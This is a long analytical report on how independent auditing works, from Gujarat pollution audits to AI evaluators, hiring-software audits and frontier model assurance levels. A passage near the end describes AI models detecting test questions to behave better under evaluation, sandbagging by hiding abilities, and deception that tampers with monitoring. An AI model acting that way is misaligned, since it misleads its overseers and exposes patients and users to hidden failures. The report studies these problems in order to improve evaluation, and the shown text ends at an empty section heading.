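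The price of an audit suggested that the safeguards had failed. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. Plants that reported a payment had paid about $480 on average, and some audits cost as little as $200, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one.

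| Change | How it worked | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor | Plants looked for lenient auditors |
| Central payment | Auditors received a flat $900 from a common pool | Plants could pay for good results, and fees did not cover the work |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges measured 20% of the readings again, unannounced, typically ten days later | Auditors could invent readings |
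| Pay for accuracy, in the second year only | The more accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700 | Auditors gained nothing from careful work |

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard.

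Under the new system, such false readings were about 80% less common. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors moving into the new system cannot explain the result. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

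About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most reason to respond to a truthful audit.

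The evidence on false reports is firmer than the estimate of the pollution effect, whose size is uncertain. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. But reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could keep a higher fee and do no more work if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients without random assignment. The study lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

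An AI assessment is harder to check than a measurement of boiler smoke. In Gujarat the law set a numerical limit, and two teams could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. To repeat an AI assessment, a second laboratory would need the same version of the model and the same definition of a dangerous answer. The failure of Gujarat's old audit system is still directly relevant to AI, because qualifications, certification and rotation did not produce honest reports while the client chose and paid the auditor.

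### Evaluators who take no fee

Several prominent AI evaluators charge no fee. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, and also lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters. AI companies give it access and free tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for this work but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

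Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, publishes how much of its money comes from people at AI firms. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows it to accept money from developers, but it received none directly from them in 2025 and had not carried out a paid evaluation. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce does not accept funding that gives a donor editorial control, and the organisation itself holds no shares in AI developers.

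Transluce is unusually candid in publishing these figures, but they may leave out some donors with stakes in AI firms. It counts people as employees only if they worked for a developer when they donated. A founder who had left a month earlier with a large shareholding would not count, and neither would an outside investor.

It's unclear whether such donations make an evaluator lenient. An employee who gives unrestricted money to an outside evaluator may want a tougher check on the employer. But a damaging report could lower the value of the company's shares, leaving the donor with less to give. This effect is probably small. If Anthropic employees gave in proportion to the value of their shares, a 10% fall would cost Transluce about 3% of its revenue. Transluce would lose much more if those donors thought a report unfair and stopped giving altogether.

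Access may be the stronger influence. METR could not have evaluated Anthropic's research without the company's data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could also redact non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Evaluators know that a company can refuse them access next time, even if it never threatens to, and their donors presumably give partly because of the access they have obtained.

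In its public *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with its host that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR therefore did not merely repeat Anthropic's view. However, one disagreement is a weak test of independence, since a company can tolerate some criticism from an evaluator that shares its main conclusion.

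A biased report would also be hard to recognise. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. That result might please investors and alarm regulators, so the company could have reasons to want the number higher or lower. In Gujarat, the auditors had a clear incentive to report low readings, and the back-checks measured how inaccurate their readings were. No comparable measurement seems to exist for AI evaluators.

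### AEF-1 and the shared job market

The evaluators have written rules to protect their independence. Transluce's *Governance* page records that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. The standard covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, and comes with a checklist for each evaluation. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards to which METR staff contributed.

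Under AEF-1, a developer may not have organisational or financial control over its evaluator. The evaluator must publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation. One checklist item covers whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1. The Forum's 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, adds that evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings.

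Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, is a sharp critic of these arrangements. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money and careers among the Forum's twelve members. He found that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He uses a test from METR's own policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks the public would not accept the same arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

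After that essay, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, replied that the standard has large gaps:

- The staffing question covers only current work. An evaluator can answer "No" for someone who has just left the developer, recently consulted for it, or has a job offer from it. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

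- The rule against financial control covers the developer under evaluation but does not expressly cover its competitors. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1, but could carry on with the work.

- Evaluators have little protection against the threat of losing future access.

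Bak-Coleman's most striking example comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was correct, and METR went beyond the checklist's requirements by disclosing the talks in its published notes on the process. But the case supports Bak-Coleman's point about the wording, because an evaluator who hopes to join a company may have more reason to please it than one who already has a secure job there. METR's staff on the project was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so one evaluator could have done a substantial share of the work.

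He gives two other cases from the same job market. One person consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the official safety report on its GPT-4o model, then later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR received credit for work on a METR report covering OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the researcher's job at OpenAI.

Credit ratings offer some evidence on whether job prospects change findings. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that analysts who later joined a company they had rated gave it inflated ratings before they moved. But Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts, so the hope of a better job can also encourage good work. The danger seems greatest when evaluators assess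 a company that may hire them, as in the METR case.

Bak-Coleman anticipates the replies that some wealthy donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees of AI firms have sold their shares. He answers that he objects to the structure rather than to anyone's intentions. Transluce's policy does go somewhat further than the AEF-1 questions he criticises. Its staff must report potential conflicts, and it removes people from evaluations of a developer's systems if they have a significant financial interest in that developer, directly or through a spouse or dependant.

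His evidence shows that the ties exist and that AEF-1 misses some of them, but not that any finding would have been different without them. The ties still matter to a reader deciding how much to rely on an approval, because outsiders cannot check most of the work.

### Assigned assessors and pooled money

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat system. It calls on Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would fund the system through fees. They could then no longer shop for a lenient auditor, and an auditor could publish a harsh report without losing the next assignment.

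The weak point is that developers would choose whether to join. Participation was a problem in Gujarat even though plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity. About three plants in ten submitted none in a given year, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that stayed out. An AI developer with something to hide would find a voluntary scheme easier to avoid. Congress could discourage developers from staying out, for example by requiring an assigned audit for government contracts.

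Assignment also requires enough competent auditors, and they are scarce in AI. An auditor may need weeks to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators could assign the same auditor for longer than a year when a client's business is hard to learn. The auditor would also need a right of entry, because otherwise the developer could still decide how much the auditor saw.

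A simpler option is to pool the money and let someone else choose the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable to support enough evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several of those developers, would bring them together and help start the fund. An evaluator paid from the pool could write a harsh report on one company without risking that company's next payment. But developers share an interest in mild findings, and if they could reduce their contributions each year, evaluators would still have reason to please them as a group. A compulsory levy or a multi-year commitment would weaken that pressure.

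Governments could pay instead. Public money would free evaluators from the industry and from donors with shares in it, but would make them depend on the government. A government that wants its own AI companies to succeed, or fears embarrassment over a system it has bought, may not want evaluators to report problems. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent. Mixed funding would be safer than any single source, because an evaluator could then afford to lose a funder.

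### Cooling-off periods and licences

Pooled money would not have removed the conflict in METR's job-talks case, because the reward would have been a salary. A cooling-off period addresses this kind of conflict by making people wait before they move between an assessor and a client. American law, for example, bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

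A long ban would work badly in AI, because developers employ many of the people who know how advanced models work. If former employees had to wait four years before evaluating such models, much of their knowledge would be out of date. A ban on evaluators joining developers might discourage people from becoming evaluators at all. A narrower rule could require evaluators to leave a project as soon as job talks with the developer begin, and to disclose any work for that developer or its competitors in the previous 48 months. This rule would have covered all three of Bak-Coleman's staffing examples without excluding former employees from the field.

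Britain's plans focus on assessors' professional standards. The government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, proposes that a consortium draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need. The government hopes this will lead to professional certification or registration. Common standards could help buyers recognise incompetent assessors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

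Professional standards alone would probably not make paid assessors more candid. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and certificates, and the same audit firms that reported accurately under the new system understated pollution under the old one. The problem was their incentives. A public register of auditors, which California lawmakers have considered, has the same limitation if the client still chooses from the list.

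A licence could do more, because an assessor can lose it. In the earlier example, a false pass brought in $300,000 and exposure cost $6 million, so the assessor would stay honest only if the chance of exposure was at least 5%. If losing a licence raised the cost of exposure to $15 million, a 2% chance would be enough. But if the regulator never checks, the value of the licence makes no difference. Gujarat's regulator had the power to strike off dishonest auditors, but mostly gave their reports a cursory review because it already believed they were inaccurate.

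These details will matter more if audits become compulsory. The journalist Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The Gujarat audits were mandatory too, and under the old system the requirement mainly created a market for cheap, favourable reports. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

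A regulator could adapt the back-check to AI. The developer would deposit a frozen copy of the tested model in a secure facility, and the assessor would deposit its questions and scoring rules. For a random fifth of assessments, a second team would repeat the test and add questions of its own. Repeated gaps between the two results in the client's favour would be a good reason to investigate, though a large gap would not prove dishonesty, since competent teams can disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer. The developer would have to trust a second team with its model, and the regulator would have to make sure the second team did not also depend on the developer for work.

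## What was tested, and what the approval is taken to cover

A second team that repeats a test can catch an assessor who misreported the results, but not a client who quotes an accurate report and claims more than the assessor examined. The dosing company did this when it described a test of version 4 with 600 questions as "independently tested for safety". HireVue and pymetrics, the two sellers of hiring software, each commissioned an audit in 2020. Both sets of auditors wrote down what they had left out, but someone who read only the headline could still have misunderstood what the audit covered.

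### HireVue and pymetrics

HireVue's software scores job applicants' recorded interviews. In April and May 2020, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) examined one use of it, a set of ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. The software scored each applicant on eight qualities, such as adaptability and communication, based on webcam answers and games, and then ranked the applicants. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

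According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), its review of HireVue was "not a comprehensive audit". It left out the assessments that HireVue builds for particular clients, and the use it covered was not necessarily common or representative of the company's business. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a hard case because more can be learned from hard cases. ORCAA interviewed HireVue employees, a client, groups that represent minority and neurodivergent applicants, and a fairness researcher. ORCAA and HireVue then agreed on a list of fixes, and ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of which ones it had made. Within those limits, ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

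When HireVue (2021) announced the result on 12 January, it changed the opening of the sentence it quoted from ORCAA. ORCAA had written "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones. The press release had "[HireVue] assessments", which most readers would take to mean all of HireVue's assessments. The release mentioned that ORCAA had looked at an assessment for early-career candidates, but called it a "representative use case", although ORCAA had specifically declined to call it representative. In the blog post *Industry leadership*, published the same day, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), also called the assessment representative, and put "HireVue" inside the quotation without brackets.

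The software had also changed since the spring. HireVue had started to score very short answers by algorithm instead of passing them to a person, had altered how its models handled synonyms, and was removing facial movements from older models one at a time. ORCAA had not checked these changes, which may all have been improvements, so its verdict applied to software that HireVue had already partly replaced.

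Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, and that ORCAA had worked from documents without analysing the company's data or testing its models. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue said in its defence that the press release named the specific use and that anyone could read the report, though VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* notes that readers had to sign a legal agreement first. HireVue also said that it had not limited ORCAA's access, that ORCAA had asked for a single use case, and that this use case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. The overlap may well have been real, but it was not one of ORCAA's findings.

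The pymetrics audit went much deeper. Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, had the source code for the company's game-based screening product and the working files from seven completed client projects, including the full data for one. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run. In one test, they fed in corrupted data about a client's employees to see whether a biased model could pass the company's bias check, and none did. They also found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the check and deploying a biased model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought gave reasonable protection.

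The pymetrics audit listed more exclusions than ORCAA's. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of fairness test or look at combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games measure anything that matters in a job, or how pymetrics rechecks models already in use. Their results covered the standard product in the summer of 2020, not versions customised for clients or later releases.

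A buyer who knew only that outsiders had audited pymetrics for fairness could therefore still pay for games that don't identify good workers. The company's bias check compares the pass rates of different groups. A lottery would usually satisfy that check too, but would be no use for finding good workers. Wilson and colleagues, who are computer scientists, wrote that judging the games was beyond their expertise. That was a good reason not to assess whether the games work, but a buyer would have to read the paper to learn that nobody had done so.

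### New York's Local Law 144

HireVue later commissioned wider audits, which began in January 2023 and covered race, gender and combinations of the two across several job levels. It had a legal reason to do so. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required any employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

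The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains, a group's impact ratio is the rate at which the tool selects its members, divided by the highest rate for any group. Suppose 1,000 men and 600 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 400 of the men (40%) and 180 of the women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

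Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. The required tests cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not reveal a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants. An impact ratio also does not show whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also do not settle whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The choice matters because employers often use several tools in a row, and small disparities multiply. Three tools that each have an impact ratio of 0.85 for women would each satisfy the four-fifths rule, but together they would give women a ratio of about 0.61.

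Several employers may also rely on the same audit as long as it includes their data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*. Suppose ten employers of equal size pool their figures. Nine select 40% of both men and women, while the tenth selects 40% of men and 20% of women. The pooled selection rate is 38% for women and 40% for men, a ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer can publish that ratio even though its own is 0.5.

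In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the problems they met. They work for a company that built software to help employers comply with the law, so they had little reason to criticize the software.

### Missing reports

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined what employers had done about the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites as though looking for work, for up to 30 minutes each. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

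The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

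The published reports were strikingly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, though the tools in the published reports may have been more even-handed. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that, before their search began, had taken down a report with two low ratios.

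Employers had a financial reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published ratio of 0.6 could support a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. The researchers could not prove that this was why employers held reports back, and their sample over-represented firms that hire Cornell graduates. But a reader who saw only the published reports would probably have had too favourable a view of the tools in use, even if every number in them was right. The auditors had also left out a fifth of the ratios, as the rules allow for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

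*Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city department that enforces the law had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

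The law firm DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, so it has an interest in making enforcement sound imminent. But the department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which suggests that it did not dispute the main findings. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) provides for a study of how such tools affect employees.

### DNA software that met the standard

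*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) tests whether professional standards, which experts write in detail, are a better way to settle what an audit covers. It examines software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA from crime scenes. The software compares a suspect's DNA with a sample that may contain DNA from several people, and calculates how much better the evidence fits if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did. By March 2025, laboratories had used STRmix, one of the two leading programs, in more than 690,000 cases.

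Before a laboratory uses such a program in real cases, it has to run its own tests, which should establish the range of samples for which the program works acceptably. A laboratory might find, for example, that it can trust the results for mixtures from up to three people but not five. ASB 018, a national standard published in 2020, sets out what the tests must include. The laboratories are separate from the company that wrote the software, but they have an interest in the result because they want to use the program.

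Jin and colleagues treated the tests as audits and read five public reports. They concluded that all five could count as compliant but fell short of what the standard's writers had wanted. The writers wanted laboratories to test the whole process, including the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a sample, which has a large effect on the result. The laboratories mainly tested the software. They avoided describing errors as failures and did not use them to set limits on the kinds of sample the software should handle. Their reports also left out details an outsider would need to check the claims.

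The researchers blame the wording of the standard. It leaves important terms undefined and requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" various factors, which a laboratory can do in a sentence with little or no testing. Five reports are a small sample, and the laboratories may have done work that they didn't write up. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court admitted a program's results partly because the program complied with the relevant standards.

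### Testing a model that keeps changing

A hiring tool or a DNA program does one job, while a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, does thousands and may be altered by its developer every week. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. At best, an assessor could send questions to a particular system and read its answers for a few weeks or months, and saw a limited amount of internal information. The developer also has a say in when the work happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes its member companies as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce a meaningful result.

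A short test can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000. An assessor who runs 3,000 conversations has only a 26% chance of seeing it. If the public has a million conversations with the model each day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day. Some failures also appear only when a skilled person deliberately tries to cause them, and malicious users will have longer to practise than the assessor did.

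A sound result can still mislead if a test of one part is treated as a test of the whole, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". They describe several ways to make it. A developer may have many models in use, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, while the auditor sees only the flagship. The model may stay the same while the developer changes its instructions, filters or connected tools, as the dosing company did when it connected its assistant to patient records. Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when another program splits the job into harmless-looking steps. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but store its models insecurely, so that a thief could run a stolen model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

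A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose the dosing assistant identifies 480 of the laboratory's 600 questions as test questions, perhaps because they are tidier than nurses' real questions, and answers those more carefully. It gives no dangerous answers to those 480 and three to the other 120. The laboratory reports an error rate of 0.5%, but nurses would encounter a rate of 2.5%. Asking another 6,000 tidy questions would make the laboratory more confident in the 0.5% figure without correcting it.

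A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model hides a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose. Wilson and colleagues only had to keep their tests secret from pymetrics, but the assessor of a modern model also has to disguise them from the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the search for sandbagging only in audits that last months and give the auditor some access to the model's internal workings, not in a basic audit of a few weeks.

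Some tests measure the wrong thing, however well the assessor runs them. For example, Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that some "safety" benchmarks track general capability. A high score on one of them can still matter, since patients are safer if the dosing assistant makes fewer mistakes because it knows more pharmacology. But the score doesn't measure whether the assistant might show a nurse the wrong patient's records, and a more capable model could do more damage if someone misused it.

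The models in that study are now old, but the same doubt applies to newer tests. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum advised reviewers to ask whether a test for biological weapons risk measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. It raised a similar question about hacking exercises, which may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. A developer may therefore learn little about the actual danger from passing or failing such a test.

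### When AI checks AI

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so assessors increasingly have AI systems do it. In the dosing case, the laboratory might use a model to mark the 600 answers and flag the dangerous ones. If that model comes from the same family as the assistant, both may have learned the same wrong dose for a drug, and the marking model will accept the assistant's mistake as correct.

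Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, show how much this can matter. If two checkers each miss a share p of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both miss a fault = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When the correlation between two checkers' misses is 0, knowing which faults one missed doesn't help predict which the other missed. When it is 1, both miss exactly the same faults. If each checker misses 10% of faults, 1% get past both at a correlation of 0, and 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) get past both at a correlation of 0.5. The second checker therefore catches 90% of the faults that got past the first at a correlation of 0, but only 45% at 0.5.

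Adding more checkers of the same kind barely helps. In the paper's model, checkers that share the same components all miss certain faults. With the figures above, these make up about 5.3% of all faults, so no number of extra checkers of this kind could bring the joint miss rate below that. Adding a single checker with unrelated blind spots would help more, even if it missed 40% of faults on its own, because it and the first checker would together miss 4%.

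There is some evidence that real AI checkers overlap heavily. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were together worth about two independent opinions. By their formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.44. Buying models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independence.

Human checkers also miss some of the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. The 1% figure is best read as a lower limit that real pairs of checkers will seldom reach. In the dosing case, the laboratory could learn more about its own marker by having a pharmacist re-mark a random sample of the answers the marker had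 passed.

### Writing down the limits

If an approval is good evidence about only one version and one use, the assessor can say so in the approval itself. The dosing laboratory could have written a scope statement like this:

| Part of the statement | Possible wording | What it would have ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 4, with the instructions and filters in use on 14 March | Citing the report for version 5 |
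| Use | Typed questions from nurses about adult doses | Relying on it in a children's ward |
| Exclusions | No patient records, and no attempts to trick the assistant | Advertising the product as "tested for safety" |
| Expiry date | 14 September | Citing the report for years |
| Triggers | Lapses at once if the company retrains the model, connects new data or learns of a serious error | Releasing the June version on the strength of the March test |

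The triggers matter more than the expiry date. An audit under New York's law is valid for a year, which is a long time for software that may change every week. Brundage and colleagues want findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. The auditor would also need a way to detect changes, because a company can change a filter without changing the version number. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors take a statistical "signature" of the model they tested and compare it with the one customers are using.

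Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a similar label for each piece of evidence behind an audit. It would record whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what the auditor excluded and why. They give the example of a provider that collected data from 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have captured only part of the page. Nobody had tampered with those records, so they would have passed any test of authenticity, but they would still have misled a reader who took them for the whole page.

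A scope statement tells readers what the assessor looked at but not how hard. For that, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions and answers from several versions of a system, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
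| 2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the system's workings, internal records, and interviews across the company | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and staff, with the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
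| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted encryption |

At level 1, the auditor largely relies on what the company says. A fair conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call level 1 an audit. The dosing test probably falls short even of level 1, since the laboratory examined only one version and, as far as anyone recorded, no internal documents.

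An auditor at level 2 relies mainly on direct evidence. They could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the company had followed its release rules for a particular launch. Level 2 is also the lowest level at which auditors check that the model they tested is the one in use, so it is the first that would have exposed the switch to version 5. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic were closer to this level in length and access, although METR was studying the pace of research there, not auditing a product.

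Level 3 is for readers who worry that the company might hide something. The auditor watches major training runs and releases as they happen, and can account for the company's computing power well enough to rule out a large secret project. Level 4 is for readers who assume that the company, or a government behind it, is trying to cheat. It borrows from arms control and is intended for uses such as checking that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

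They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. When they wrote, only level 1 was in use. They expected level 2 to be practical by the middle of 2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, and so would gain from more auditing, but they were candid enough to include a column of likely misses.

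Each higher level brings more certainty but also covers more of the company, because the levels are mainly meant to assess a developer's overall risk. An ordinary buyer such as a hospital wants to be very sure about one product and may not care how the company runs its other projects. No level describes a deep audit of a single system, so the hospital would also need the scope statement.

Retesting would also be expensive. The authors loosely estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so commissioning one after every monthly update would cost a developer at least $3.6 million a year. They propose matching the check to the speed of change. Automated monitoring would cover settings that change daily, a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and matters that change slowly, such as management, would be examined thoroughly at intervals. The dosing laboratory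 could cheaply rerun its 600 questions after each small update and save the full assessment for changes like the link to patient records.

### Do readers heed the limits?

HireVue's press release is discouraging because it did not reflect ORCAA's caveats, even though they were on the first page or two of an eight-page report. Journalists and researchers noticed the discrepancy, but customers who saw only the release would not have known to check the report.

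In the study by Wright and colleagues, students looked for audit reports as job applicants in New York might. Although they had training and a clear goal, they clicked through 19 pages on average when looking for a report and often ran out of time. Fewer than a third of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports, though the researchers had told them to flag anything plausible. None of the real reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that, at best, such disclosures help some people in some circumstances.

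Courts have done better with DNA evidence. Jin and colleagues describe two federal cases, *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, in which the judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In a third, *United States v. Lewis*, the court admitted some of the results and excluded others on similar grounds. These judges had a specific limit to apply, a sample to compare with it, a duty to decide and probably a defence lawyer who pointed out the mismatch.

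The laboratories in the five audits that Jin and colleagues studied had set no such limit. A hospital that buys the dosing assistant may also not learn that the March report covers versions only up to 4, because nobody at the sale has a reason to mention it. The hospital could use its contract to require the company to show a current report naming the installed version before each update goes live.

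## What the assessor may say, and what readers are told

A hospital that asks for a current report will see only what the laboratory was free to publish. Suppose the laboratory's notes on version 4 show that all three dangerous answers came from the 40 questions about patients with kidney disease. The error rate for those questions is 7.5%, compared with 0.5% overall. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 20%, but a nurse on a kidney ward would want to know that the errors were all in this group.

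The laboratory puts the breakdown in its draft. The company objects that a list of question types would help competitors, so the laboratory publishes only the total, which is below the agreed limit. The company's marketing staff never see the warning about kidney patients, so even a careful press release would leave it out.

### Between the notes and the press release

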